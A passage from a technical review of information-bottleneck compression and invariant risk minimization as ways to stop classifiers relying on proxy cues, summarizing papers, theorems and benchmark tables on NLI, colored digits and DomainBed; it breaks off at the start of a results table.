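In text, the best-known proxy cues come from natural language inference. A model receives two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In two large datasets, SNLI and MNLI, the wording of the hypothesis often reveals the answer. A classifier given only the hypothesis is right 62% of the time on SNLI and 54% on MNLI, compared with 33% for guessing.

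In *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021) inserted a VIB between BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, and its classifier. They reason that the task can be solved without shortcuts, so shortcuts must be redundant once the model has captured the meaning of both sentences. They also hypothesize that it takes many superficial features to predict as well as a few deep ones. If both claims are right, this is the favorable case for compression, in which the intended cue is fully informative and the shortcuts take more bits to store.

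The VIB helped most when training data were scarce. With 200 training examples, it raised accuracy on the matching test data by 2.7 points for SNLI, 3.7 for MNLI and 4.1 for a set of film reviews. With 6,000 examples, the gains were mostly below one point, and on one dataset accuracy fell slightly.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues then took models trained on 6,000 examples from SNLI or MNLI and tested them on 15 inference datasets. The VIB raised average accuracy over plain BERT by 5.51 points after training on SNLI and by 3.83 after training on MNLI. Weight decay, a standard regularizer, gave gains of about one point. The VIB's effect ranged across datasets from a gain of 16.8 points to a loss of 4.8.

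They also tested whether the representation still contained the clues in the hypothesis by freezing each trained encoder and training a new classifier to predict the answer from the representation of the hypothesis alone. On SNLI's development set, the new classifier's accuracy was 53.73% with plain BERT and 36.65% with the VIB, the latter being close to guessing. Part of this drop may come from noise, because the new classifier received noisy samples from the VIB encoder but noise-free representations from BERT.

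The "hard" subsets of SNLI and MNLI allow a more direct check because they contain only pairs that a hypothesis-only model misclassifies. If the VIB had stopped the model from relying on the hypothesis, accuracy should have risen more on these subsets than on the full test sets.

| Trained and tested on | BERT | BERT with VIB | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, full test set | 80.54% | 81.81% | 1.3 |
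| SNLI, hard subset | 65.72% | 68.35% | 2.6 |
| MNLI, full test set | 72.73% | 74.67% | 1.9 |
| MNLI, hard subset | 59.74% | 61.19% | 1.5 |

On SNLI, the gap between the full set and the hard subset narrowed from 14.8 points to 13.5, but on MNLI it widened slightly. So the VIB improved the models overall, but most of their apparent reliance on the hypothesis remained.

Two features of the experimental design make it hard to attribute the transfer gains to compression. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose the settings, including β, separately for each target dataset using labelled examples from it, which a developer preparing for an unknown environment would not have. The researchers also compared the VIB with the same added layer at β = 0 on three other tasks, but not on the 15 transfer datasets. On those three tasks, the layer without the penalty gave more than half of the improvement in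 each of the main scores.

### Detecting hallucinations in vision-language models

More recently, *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a VIB classifier to predict whether a vision-language model's answer is a hallucination, meaning that it describes something not in the picture. The classifier takes as input the outputs of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the picture and text.

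One test used pictures that had been rotated, blurred or changed in brightness, without training the detector on such changes. The scores are AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random correct answer. On POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is in a picture, the VIB detector's score fell from 96.52% to 88.78%, while the best competing detector's fell from 94.87% to 84.77%. On picture captions, the VIB detector lost 1.5 points and its competitor lost 7.7.

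In another test, they trained the detector on POPE questions whose absent objects are common in the dataset, then tested it on other benchmarks. The detector lost less accuracy than the alternatives, one of which lost 32.4% on a benchmark of longer descriptions.

Removing the KL penalty lowered a related score for Qwen2.5-VL from 96.40% to 92.11% on POPE and from 80.79% to 67.34% on the longer descriptions, but this comparison used data like the training data. In the shifted tests, the competing detectors differed from VIB-Probe in their inputs and architecture as well as in the penalty, so the tests don't isolate the effect of compression. Blurring also doesn't remove proxy cues, since a detector that had learned to flag certain objects could still do so in a blurred picture.

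### Mutual information while a network learns a planted patch

In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) found that networks that rely on shortcuts hold less information about their inputs, whereas they should hold more if compression reliably removed shortcuts. They trained a network without a compression penalty to sort MNIST digits into odd and even, after adding a small white patch to one corner of every even digit in the training set. They tracked an upper bound on I(X;Z) during training.

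The bound rose at first, then fell sharply as the network began to rely on the patch. The loss on digits without patches increased from about that point. A map of which pixels affected the answer confirmed that the network was mostly using the patch.

The effect depended on how reliable the patch was. From 50% upward, the information settled at a lower level when a larger share of the even digits had the patch. Adnan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in photographs of faces selected so that everyone labelled male had black hair and everyone labelled female had blond hair. Information about the input settled at a lower level than in data without this shortcut.

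In these networks, I(X;Z) was lower when the classifier relied on the patch as a proxy, so a penalty on I(X;Z) would favor using the patch. A sufficiently flexible encoder could instead recognize the digit and pass on only whether it was odd or even, which also takes one bit, but the networks trained without the patch did not compress that far.

To make mutual information computable, Adnan and colleagues used an idealized model of infinitely wide networks, which behave more simply than real ones. The trend in their measurements is therefore probably more reliable than the exact values.

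### Limits of the estimate

Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that when each input has only one label, changing β in the exact objective fails to trade prediction against compression. They also show that every point on the curve of best trade-offs then has a trivial solution, in which the encoder determines the label, passes it on with some fixed probability and otherwise sends a blank. Varying that probability gives the whole curve. Knowing that an encoder is optimal at a given level of compression therefore does not show which cue it used. Kolchinsky and colleagues propose a different objective that lets a developer choose a point on the curve, but the trivial solutions remain.

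The VIB's KL penalty is also an upper bound, sometimes a loose one, on the information the code holds about the input. A low penalty guarantees that the code holds little of this information, but a high penalty may only mean that the codes fit the prior badly. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* points out that a single Gaussian prior pulls the codes for all classes toward the same center, and its method learns a separate prior for each class. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) describes another variant with a more flexible prior, the conditional entropy bottleneck, whose results compared favorably with the VIB's. It suggests that this flexibility may be one reason.

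Both variants penalize I(X;Z|Y), the information about the input beyond the label, instead of I(X;Z). Since I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), penalizing it with weight b ranks codes exactly as the ordinary objective does with β = b/(1 + b), so the same codes are optimal. In the two-cue example with deterministic codes, the best code is still the background alone for every b between 0.30 and 2.5. Trained networks may behave differently because the bounds and priors differ, but the spiking-network experiments tested noise and adversarial attacks, not proxy cues.

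I(X;Z) can also depend on the code's scale. If the input and the code are both continuous and the encoder adds no noise, I(X;Z) can be infinite, so Kolchinsky and colleagues recommend adding noise or rounding the code. With added noise, the value depends on how large the noise is relative to the code. A Gaussian code with standard deviation 1 and noise with standard deviation 0.1 holds 3.33 bits about the input. Doubling the code's scale while keeping the noise the same raises this to 4.32 bits, although the code represents the same features.

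The VIB's fixed prior discourages the network from shrinking its activations and rescaling them later, but the variance penalty that Arpit and colleagues use does not. Halving every first-layer activation cuts this penalty to a quarter, and the next layer can double its weights to compensate. The network then makes the same predictions and has discarded no information, so a fall in the penalty is not by itself evidence that the network has removed a spurious cue.

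### A guarantee for data like the training data

There is a mathematical reason to expect compression to help with ordinary test error. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, prove a bound on the generalization gap, the difference between a network's expected loss on new data and its loss on the n training examples. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is at most about

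√((I(X;Z|Y) + I(encoder; training set)) / n).

The first term is the information the representation holds about the input beyond the label. The second measures how much the trained encoder depends on the particular examples in its training set.

The second term is necessary because an encoder can overfit even when its code stores very little. It could memorize the label of every training photograph and pass on only that label. The code would hold one bit but be useless on new photographs. An earlier conjecture, which used I(X;Z) alone, fails for this reason. It also put the information in an exponent, so 10 bits entered the formula as 1,024 rather than as 10, as they do in the proved bound. In experiments, Kawaguchi and colleagues found that estimates of the main terms predicted the generalization gap well. They stress that controlling this information can reduce the gap but is not necessary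 for reducing it.

The theorem assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. In the two-cue example, a code that keeps only the background, which is the proxy, holds 0.286 bits beyond the label, and a code that keeps only the shape holds 0.469. If the encoders depend equally on their training examples, the bound is therefore tighter for the background. That is correct for new photographs from the same farms, but the theorem does not apply to a farm where the background does not predict the label.

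## Compression combined with invariance across environments

It takes photographs from several farms to show that grass is an unreliable predictor of cows from one farm to the next, and grass must accompany cows more often on some of those farms than on others. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which uses such differences to exclude proxy cues like grass without anyone having to name them. Ahuja and colleagues added a compression penalty to IRM, and argue that invariance and compression each remove proxies that the other leaves in place.

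### Invariant risk minimization

Suppose the two-cue example now includes two farms. The shape matches the label 90% of the time on both, while the background matches it 95% of the time on the first farm and 85% on the second. The best forecast from grass alone is a 0.95 chance of a cow on the first farm and 0.85 on the second, so no single forecast is best on both. Using both cues doesn't help, because a camel-like shape on grass is a cow with probability 0.68 on the first farm and 0.39 on the second. A cow-like shape alone gives a 0.90 chance of a cow on both farms.

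IRM turns this observation into an invariance constraint. It minimizes

Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must also minimize Rₑ(w∘Φ) in each environment e separately.

Here Φ is the encoder, w is the predictor on top of it, and Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) prove in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that, for the usual losses, the constraint holds exactly when the expected label given the representation is the same in every environment. In the two-farm example, the only deterministic code that satisfies the constraint and provides any information about the label is the one that keeps the shape alone, which compression never produced in the single-farm version.

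The exact constraint puts one optimization inside another, which is hard to solve for a neural network. The practical version, called IRMv1, fixes the predictor to multiply the encoder's output by w = 1 and checks whether a slightly different multiplier would do better in any environment:

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

If the forecasts are too confident on one farm, shrinking them would lower that farm's loss, so the slope is not zero and the training objective adds a penalty weighted by λ.

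### Proxies that invariance cannot exclude

Suppose instead that the shape determines the label, and the background matches the shape 95% of the time on one farm and 85% on the other. Once the shape is known, the background adds no information about the label on either farm. A representation that contains both cues therefore satisfies the constraint, so IRM can keep the background.

This is the fully informative case described earlier. Ahuja and colleagues call the intended cue *partially informative* if, in at least one environment, the rest of the input still helps predict the label once the cue is known.

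Their two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong in the fully informative case. Code each cue as +1 for cow and −1 for camel, and let a linear classifier answer "cow" when

a × shape + b × background

is positive. Every classifier with a greater than the absolute value of b makes no errors on the training data, however many farms the data come from. With a = 1 and b = 0.8, for example, a camel on grass scores −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, which is correctly a camel.

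The weight on the background does no harm as long as the background is always +1 or −1. But if a new farm has greener grass, with a value of 1.5, the same camel scores +0.2 and the classifier labels it "cow". Only the classifier with b = 0 is safe whatever value the background takes.

Among the error-free classifiers, the one with b equal to zero has the score with the lowest entropy. Its score takes two values and has an entropy of 1 bit. When b is not zero, the score takes four values, and its entropy is 1.47 bits if the cues agree 90% of the time. A classifier that uses only the background also has a score with 1 bit of entropy, but it makes errors. The penalty has to apply to the score because the final answer of "cow" or "camel" has an entropy of 1 bit for every error-free classifier.

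### Proxies that compression cannot exclude

The next example from Ahuja and colleagues reverses the roles. The label is the exclusive or of two fair bits, with the result flipped at random in a fraction q of cases. The proxy copies the label with an error rate that varies between environments but stays below q.

Suppose q is 25% and the proxy is wrong 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. Storing the two intended bits takes 2 bits, while storing the proxy takes 1. The encoder could store only the exclusive or of the intended bits, which also takes 1 bit, but this would provide about 0.19 bits of information about the label, compared with about 0.39 from the proxy. Compression alone therefore favors the proxy. The invariance constraint excludes it because its reliability differs between the environments.

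Some data require both compression and invariance to isolate the feature that determines the label. Suppose that in photographs from several farms, shape determines the label except for random annotation errors, and the background always matches the shape. Each photograph also carries a stamp that copies the recorded label, errors included, with a reliability that varies from farm to farm. Invariance rules out the stamp but allows the background alongside the shape. Compression drops the background but on its own would keep the stamp, because the stamp predicts the recorded label even where the annotator was wrong.

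### The combined objective

Ahuja and colleagues' method, IB-IRM, picks the predictor whose output has the least entropy among those that satisfy the invariance constraint and have an average loss below a threshold. Without the invariance constraint, the method becomes IB-ERM, where ERM (empirical risk minimization) means ordinary training on the pooled data.

The threshold is an important difference from the ordinary bottleneck. Compression here can only choose among predictors that are already accurate, so it can't exchange accuracy for bits. The trainable version gives up this protection, because it adds everything into one loss:

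Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ (slope)² + γ Var(Φ)].

Ahuja and colleagues use three approximations to replace entropy with variance. The entropy of a continuous output has no lower limit, so they first add a little noise to the output. They then replace the entropy within each environment with the entropy of the pooled outputs, which is at least as large. Finally, they limit the entropy by limiting the variance, since a Gaussian has the greatest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. The weight γ serves the same purpose as β.

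Variance is a crude substitute, but in the two-dimensional example it works exactly. Let u be the score in favor of the correct answer when the cues agree, which happens with probability p, and let v be that score when they disagree. With an exponential loss and equally common classes, the total is

p (e⁻ᵘ + γu²) + (1 − p)(e⁻ᵛ + γv²).

Both brackets contain the same function, so u and v have the same best value. Since u = a + b and v = a − b, that means b = 0.

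Plain training also reaches b = 0 in this example, but very slowly. Without the variance term, both scores keep growing, and v lags behind because disagreements are rare. Ahuja and colleagues prove that when p is 0.9 and γ is 0.58, b/a under plain training is still at least 0.09 by the time the penalized classifier's ratio is guaranteed to have fallen to 0.001.

### Support overlap and what the theorems guarantee

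No method can succeed in every environment, since a new environment might reverse all the labels. The classification theorems assume that the input is an invertible linear mixture of intended and proxy features, that a linear rule on the intended features gives the label, and that random noise flips a fixed fraction q of labels in every environment. The distribution of the features may otherwise change. A method succeeds if its error stays at q in all such environments.

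Even that is impossible without a further assumption. Suppose the intended features of the training cows and camels leave a gap between the two classes. Many boundaries fit through the gap, and the training data don't distinguish between them. Whichever boundary an algorithm chooses, a new farm could have animals inside the gap that it misclassifies, so every deterministic algorithm fails on some farm (Theorem 2).

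The remedy is to assume *support overlap*, which means that the intended features in new environments take only values that some training environment already covers. The frequencies of those values may change. Linear regression doesn't need this assumption, because a line fitted to part of the range also gives predictions for the rest.

Theorem 3 assumes that the intended features do overlap. Plain training and IRM then both succeed if the training data also cover every combination of intended and proxy values, even with some weight on the proxy. Both fail if the proxy can take new values, like the greener grass.

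Theorem 4 supports the use of compression. It keeps the overlap assumption for the intended features, drops it for the proxies, and assumes that each proxy is a linear function of the intended features plus independent, continuous noise. Under these conditions, IB-ERM and IB-IRM succeed where plain training and IRM fail. The result depends heavily on the noise assumption, which makes every proxy a noisy copy of the intended features, so putting weight on a proxy adds entropy to the score. The argument fails when a proxy takes fewer bits to encode than the intended features.

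In the second half of Theorem 4, which covers linear regression with partially informative cues, IRM and IB-IRM succeed, while plain training and IB-ERM fail. This result requires more than 2d training environments in general position, where d is the number of input dimensions. A color photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so taken literally, the theorem would require about 300,000 training environments.

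Of the four methods, only IB-IRM has a guarantee in both cases, so Ahuja and colleagues recommend it to developers who don't know which case they face.

### How the four methods performed

They tested the methods on two kinds of colored digits and two sets of photographs.

- **Ten digits.** Each digit has its own color, which it carries in all the images of one training environment and in 90% of the other's, with the rest colored at random. Test colors are random.
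- **Two groups of digits.** The network has to tell digits below 5 from the others, after random noise has flipped 25% of the labels. The color matches the final label 90% and 80% of the time in training, and 10% in the test.
- **Terra Incognita.** These are camera-trap photographs from Beery and colleagues, with one location held out for testing.
- **COCO.** Each class of object appears on its own background color 80% of the time in training, and on colors absent from training in the test.

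| Data | Intended cue | Plain training | Compression (IB-ERM) | Invariance (IRM) | Both (IB-IRM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten digits | fully informative | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Two groups of digits | partially informative | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita | fully informative | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO | fully informative | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

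Compression and invariance each helped most where they should in theory. But on the ten-digit task, a network trained on images whose colors were unrelated to the digits reached 99.0% accuracy. Compression closed only about 30% of the gap between plain training and that network, so color must still have influenced many answers.

The 50.2% on the two groups of digits is about what guessing would give. Plain training scored only 16.8% because it followed the color, which is usually wrong in the test. Compression most likely removed the color and the shape together. Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty weights for this dataset using labelled data from the test environment, so 50.2% is roughly the best that any of the 25 weights they tried could do, and none of them removed the color while leaving the shape usable.

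IRM and IB-IRM came close to the 70.4% accuracy of a network trained without the color correlation, but their weights also had to be chosen using the test data. When Ahuja and colleagues chose the weights by accuracy on the training environments, as a developer would have to, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%. In training, color predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on average and shape at most 75%, so choosing by training accuracy favors the settings that rely most on color. On the ten digits, the two ways of choosing gave nearly the same results.

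The experiments also differ from the theory in which layer they compress. In the theorems, the penalty applies to the entropy of the output, but on the colored digits Ahuja and colleagues found that penalizing the layer before the output was much more effective. Arpit and colleagues had reported success only at the first hidden layer, so the best layer to penalize seems to depend on the data and the network.

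The remaining experiments used *linear unit tests*, which are small simulated problems with known answers. One is a linear version of the cows-and-camels problem, in which the intended cue is fully informative but its values are a hundred times smaller than the background's.

| Cow and camel unit test | Plain training | Compression | Invariance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with three environments | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
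| Error with six environments | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

With six environments, the combined method, IB-IRM, fails a test that compression alone passes. The theorem covers the exact objective for this kind of problem, so the failure probably comes from the practical loss or the choice of its weights. Ahuja and colleagues tried 20 random settings for each method, and IB-IRM has one more weight to tune than compression or invariance alone.

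In a regression test with a partially informative cue and three environments, the squared errors were 13.4 for plain training, 13.0 for compression, 11.2 for invariance and 11.7 for both, compared with 10.4 for the ideal predictor. In a third test, also with a partially informative cue, every method was close to guessing with three environments. With six, the errors were 0.33 for plain training, 0.26 for compression, 0.14 for invariance and 0.19 for both.

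The combination did not clearly beat the better of the two single penalties in any of these experiments. On the photographs it did worse than compression alone, although Ahuja and colleagues did not tune the weights for COCO and expect tuning to help. The combination is better understood as a safeguard for a developer who doesn't know whether the intended cue is fully informative, though the six-environment test shows that it can fail.

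### Other ways to combine the two

Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, express the invariance constraint as mutual information as well. Their method, IIB, maximizes

I(Z;Y) − λ I(Y;D|Z) − β I(X;Z),

where D is the identity of the environment. The middle term measures how much knowing the farm would still help to predict the label once the representation is known. To estimate it, they train two predictors, one that receives only Z and one that also receives D, and take the difference between their losses. This works with non-linear predictors, for which the gradient penalty is hard to optimize. The compression term is the VIB's.

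On the ten colored digits, IIB reached 74.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, compared with 71.8% for IB-IRM. This difference is hard to interpret because the baselines differ between papers. Li and colleagues report 11.2% for plain training and 58.5% for IB-ERM, while Ahuja and colleagues report 60.3% and 71.8% on what should be the same data. Li and colleagues also tried removing each penalty in turn, but the accuracies they report match those for a different dataset to the second decimal, so at least one of the two sets is presumably a mistake.

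They also ran IIB on DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets in which each method is tested on an environment left out of training. IIB averaged 64.9%, compared with 64.0% for the best of 13 competitors, 63.2% for plain training and 62.0% for IRM. Most of its lead over plain training came from three datasets: Terra Incognita (4.4 points), the colored digits (3.2 points) and OfficeHome, pictures of household and office objects in several styles (2.9 points). DomainBed uses the two-group version of the colored digits, which is its only dataset with a deliberately planted proxy. IIB scored 39.9% there, slightly below IRM and worse than guessing, so the model still relied on the proxy.

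The results are also sensitive to the compression weight β. On rotated digits, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowered IIB's accuracy from 95.1% to 61.1%.

*Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) combines the IRM penalty with a penalty on H(Z|Y), the within-class variation that Arpit and colleagues also penalized. It proves that this combination recovers the intended cue under three main assumptions: the learned features are a weighted sum of the intended cue and a proxy, the cue and proxy are independent given the label, and the cue varies less within a class than the proxy does.

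The last assumption determines the outcome. It is false in the original two-cue example, because the shape varies more within a class than the background does. Whether it holds for the ten colored digits depends on what the encoder has already extracted. Handwriting varies far more within a class than color does. But if the encoder has reduced the shape to the digit's identity, the shape information no longer varies within a class, while the color still has about 0.4 bits of entropy.

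The method reached 85.7% on the ten digits, the best of these methods and about two-thirds of the way from plain training to the 99.0% ceiling. Its weights were chosen using only the training environments. On the two groups of digits it scored 17.5%, no better than the others.

### Criticisms of the invariance penalty

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many environments IRM needs. In their model, the intended features have the same Gaussian distribution in every environment given the label, while the distribution of the proxy features changes. If the input is a linear function of these features, IRM needs more environments than proxy features to find the best predictor based on the intended features. For photographs with 50 independent background features, IRM would need data from at least 51 farms.

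With fewer farms, some combination of the background features can have the same relation to the label on all of them by coincidence, and so satisfy the constraint. Li and colleagues argue that compression should remove such combinations, because storing them alongside the intended cue takes extra bits. But Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor using only proxy features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower training loss than the best predictor that uses the intended features. Compression would then rule out the proxy predictor only if it happened to take more bits than the intended one.

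For non-linear models the result is worse. One can construct a predictor that nearly minimizes the IRM loss and behaves almost exactly like the ideal predictor on training data. In environments that differ enough from training, it behaves like a predictor trained without the IRM penalty on nearly every input, and its accuracy is close to zero where the proxy correlations are reversed. The penalty cannot detect this failure because it measures behavior only on the training data.

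Kamath and colleagues show that the practical version of IRM can fail even with only two binary cues and unlimited data. In their example, labels are +1 or −1, and the intended cue is right 90% of the time in both training environments. The other cue, a proxy, is right 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. The trained model still uses the proxy, forecasting 0.96 in the direction of the intended cue when the cues agree and 0.29 when they disagree.

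The correct averages are 0.95 and 0.38 in one environment, and 0.93 and 0.50 in the other. The forecasts are overconfident when the cues agree and underconfident when they disagree. Changing the multiplier w would improve one kind of forecast and worsen the other by the same amount, so the slope and the penalty are zero in both environments, even though the predictor still uses the proxy.

In a test environment where the proxy is right only 10% of the time, this predictor's squared loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for plain training and 0.18 for the exact version of IRM. All three predictors follow the intended cue in their yes-or-no answers, so this predictor's higher loss comes from its confidence rather than its accuracy. Kamath and colleagues add that small samples worsen the problem, because a representation that is invariant in the full population may not look invariant in the data.

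Ahuja and colleagues accept that these criticisms also apply to IB-IRM, since it uses the same gradient penalty. They suggest combining compression with other approximations of invariance, which is in effect what Li and colleagues did.

### Recent benchmarks

DomainBed evaluated 14 algorithms with the same procedure and, according to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), showed that most previously reported gains in this field came from inconsistent evaluation.

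IRM itself still ranks poorly on photographs. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), it scores below plain training on all four of these DomainBed datasets:

| Dataset | Plain training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 83.8% | 81.1% |
| OfficeHome | 66.6% | 58.2% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 38.7% |
| DomainNet | 41.6% | 30.6% |

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) finds that IRM and plain training perform almost equally, with averages within half a point of each other on PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS. By contrast, *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports significant improvements from IRM over plain training on a medical image benchmark.

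These comparisons test the invariance penalty without compression, and they are weaker evidence about proxies than the rankings suggest. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that the colored digits are the DomainBed dataset built to change the relation between input and label, while in the others mainly the inputs change, for instance from photographs to sketches. A method could therefore remove proxies well and still gain little on the other datasets.

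When researchers plant a proxy, the choice of environments strongly affects accuracy. In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025), IRM scored 66.8% on the two groups of digits when the color was wrong 10% and 20% of the time in the two training environments, and 72.2% when it was wrong 20% and 80% of the time. In the second arrangement, the correlations cancel if the environments are the same size, so using the color would do little to reduce error even in plain training on the pooled images. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) varied the range of the proxy's correlations in simulated data. With 2,000 examples, IRM's accuracy outside the training distribution was 83.5% with the narrowest range and 94.5% with a wide one.

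*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to shortcuts in text, creates this diversity deliberately by giving the shortcut a different strength in each training environment. This requires knowing what the shortcut is, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Testing on a single held-out environment can also make a method look better than it is. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) instead constructed the least favorable environment consistent with the training data and the assumed causal structure, and found that IRM performed much worse there than earlier papers had reported.

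Some recent evidence supports adding compression. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) compared versions of IRM by how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and its results favor the version with the bottleneck.

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the weak rankings. It argues that a model can generalize to every environment only if its representation keeps all the information the input holds about the intended cue. Methods that enforce invariance can break this condition, because with few training environments they may discard part of the intended cue along with the proxies. A compression penalty adds to that risk because it penalizes a bit about the animal's shape as much as a bit about the grass.

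## When the proxy cue takes fewer bits than the intended one

Compression favors the intended cue when the proxy takes more bits. Ahuja and colleagues ensure this in their Theorem 4 by assuming that every proxy is a noisy copy of the intended features. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) drops that assumption and constructs two small datasets in which the proxy takes fewer bits. In both, IB-IRM, which combines compression with the invariance constraint, selects the proxy.

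### A proxy that is constant within each environment

Both datasets use linear classifiers. An animal is a cow if the intended cue is positive and a camel if it is negative. In the first dataset, the intended cue equals the proxy plus independent noise.

| Environment | Proxy | Noise | Intended cue | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | −2 | −1 or 1 | −3 or −1 | all camels |
| Training 2 | 2 | −1 or 1 | 1 or 3 | all cows |
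| Test | 1 | −2 or 2 | −1 or 3 | half and half |

It is as if one farm kept only camels, the other kept only cows, and all of a farm's photographs had the same background.

A classifier that predicts "cow" whenever the proxy is positive makes no training errors and satisfies the invariance constraint. The constraint can rule out a proxy only if the label probabilities given the same proxy value differ between farms, and here no proxy value occurs on both farms.

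IB-IRM adds up the entropy within each environment. The proxy has 0 bits in each environment because it never varies there, while the intended cue has 1 bit, so the method selects the proxy. Pooling the environments would not change the ranking, since the proxy would then have 1 bit and the intended cue 2. In the test environment the proxy is always 1, so the classifier labels every animal a cow and has an error of 0.5. Both test values of the intended cue also occur in training, so the failure is not caused by a violation of the support overlap assumption.

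### Two values against six

In the second dataset, the intended cue is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4 in every environment. The label determines the proxy, which is −1 for camels and 1 for cows in one training environment, and −0.5 and 0.5 in the other. In the test environment, the proxy is 1 for camels and −1 for cows.

The intended cue has an entropy of 2.58 bits (log₂ 6) and the proxy has 1 bit. The sign of the proxy gives the right answer for every training example in both environments, so the proxy satisfies the invariance constraint. Compression then selects the proxy because it has lower entropy, and every answer in the test environment is wrong (an error of 1).

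In the earlier two-cue example, the model kept the background rather than the shape because the background predicted the label better. Here both cues predict the training labels perfectly, and the model keeps the proxy only because it takes fewer bits to store.

Both results depend on the encoder being linear, which means it can rescale the intended cue but can't merge its values. A flexible encoder could reduce the cue to its sign, which would take 0 bits per environment in the first dataset and 1 bit in the second, the same as the proxy. The objective would then be equal for the two cues, so minimizing it still wouldn't guarantee that the encoder keeps the intended one.

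### Why many-dimensional proxies are easy to separate

Deng and Jia generalize the examples in their own Theorem 2. It assumes that the intended features are bounded, separate the two classes and satisfy support overlap. It then adds two conditions:

- a linear rule that uses only the proxy features separates all training cows from all training camels, across all environments
- within each environment, the proxy features have less entropy than the intended features

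The theorem states that, under these conditions, plain training, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail, whatever accuracy threshold the developer sets. They fail because a proxy rule that makes no errors anywhere is optimal in every environment, so it satisfies the invariance constraint, and it has lower entropy than the intended rule.

For plain training and IRM, this shows only that the proxy rule ties with the intended one. For the two compression methods, the argument compares the entropy of whole sets of features, but an encoder can drop unneeded features, so compression could still select a single low-entropy intended feature if it were enough to predict the label. This problem doesn't arise in the two datasets above, where each cue is a single number.

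The separability condition is easy to meet when the proxy has many dimensions. A linear rule has one weight per dimension, so it can generally fit any labelling of as many points as there are dimensions. Deng and Jia checked this for between 100 and 10,000 dimensions. They drew as many random points as dimensions and labelled them at random, and a linear classifier fitted all the points in all 100 runs.

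If each farm has one fixed background for cows and another for camels, then n farms supply 2n points. 24 farms supply only 48 points, so with 50 background features, a rule based on the background alone can almost certainly separate them. Real backgrounds also vary between photographs of the same class, so real data have more points than this and are harder to separate.

### When compression makes a good classifier useless

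The experiments used three simulated tasks, each with five intended and five proxy features. The table gives test errors with three training environments. The last column shows results for Deng and Jia's proposed method, explained below.

| Task | Cue with less entropy | Plain training | Compression | Invariance | Both | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows and camels | intended | 45% | 22% | 45% | 23% | 22% |
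| Intended cue is proxy plus noise | proxy | 40% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 0% |
| Label determines proxy | proxy | 18% | 50% | 21% | 50% | 11% |

The papers number their tasks differently, so tasks are best matched by description. The cow-and-camel task is Example 1 in Deng and Jia's experiments but Example 2 in those of Ahuja and colleagues. In Deng and Jia's paper, the experiments called Examples 2 and 3 extend Counterexamples 1 and 2.

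The third task provides the strongest evidence against compression. It had six versions, with one, three or six environments, each with or without a random rotation that mixed the features together. Plain training had an error rate of 16 to 18% across the six versions. With compression, the error rate was 50% in all of them, no better than guessing.

Plain training did fairly well because the intended features leave a much wider gap between the classes, and gradient descent favors features with wide gaps. The compression penalty overrode this tendency because the intended features also have more entropy. Adding the penalty as a precaution would have made a mostly sound classifier useless.

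Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the failure. The researchers chose each method's settings using 20 examples from the test environment, which should have favored any setting that avoided the failure. The error with compression stayed at 50% when they increased the number of random settings tried per method from three to ten. With ten settings, the error of IRM alone fell to 2–4%, while IB-IRM's was still 36–46%. IRM did this well even with a single training environment, where it has no other environment to compare against, so its gradient penalty must also help in some way unrelated to invariance.

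Compression helps in the cow-and-camel task, but how much it helps depends on whether the model has a linear encoder in front of its linear classifier. In the training data for the table, the background and the animal always agree. When the researchers let them disagree in a few percent of cases, plain training made no test errors with the encoder and erred 45 to 50% of the time without it. Two linear layers can express the same rules as one, so the difference comes from how gradient descent trains them.

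### Results on colored digits

Deng and Jia also used the two groups of colored digits described earlier, where the color matches the label only 10% of the time in the test.

| Method | Test accuracy |
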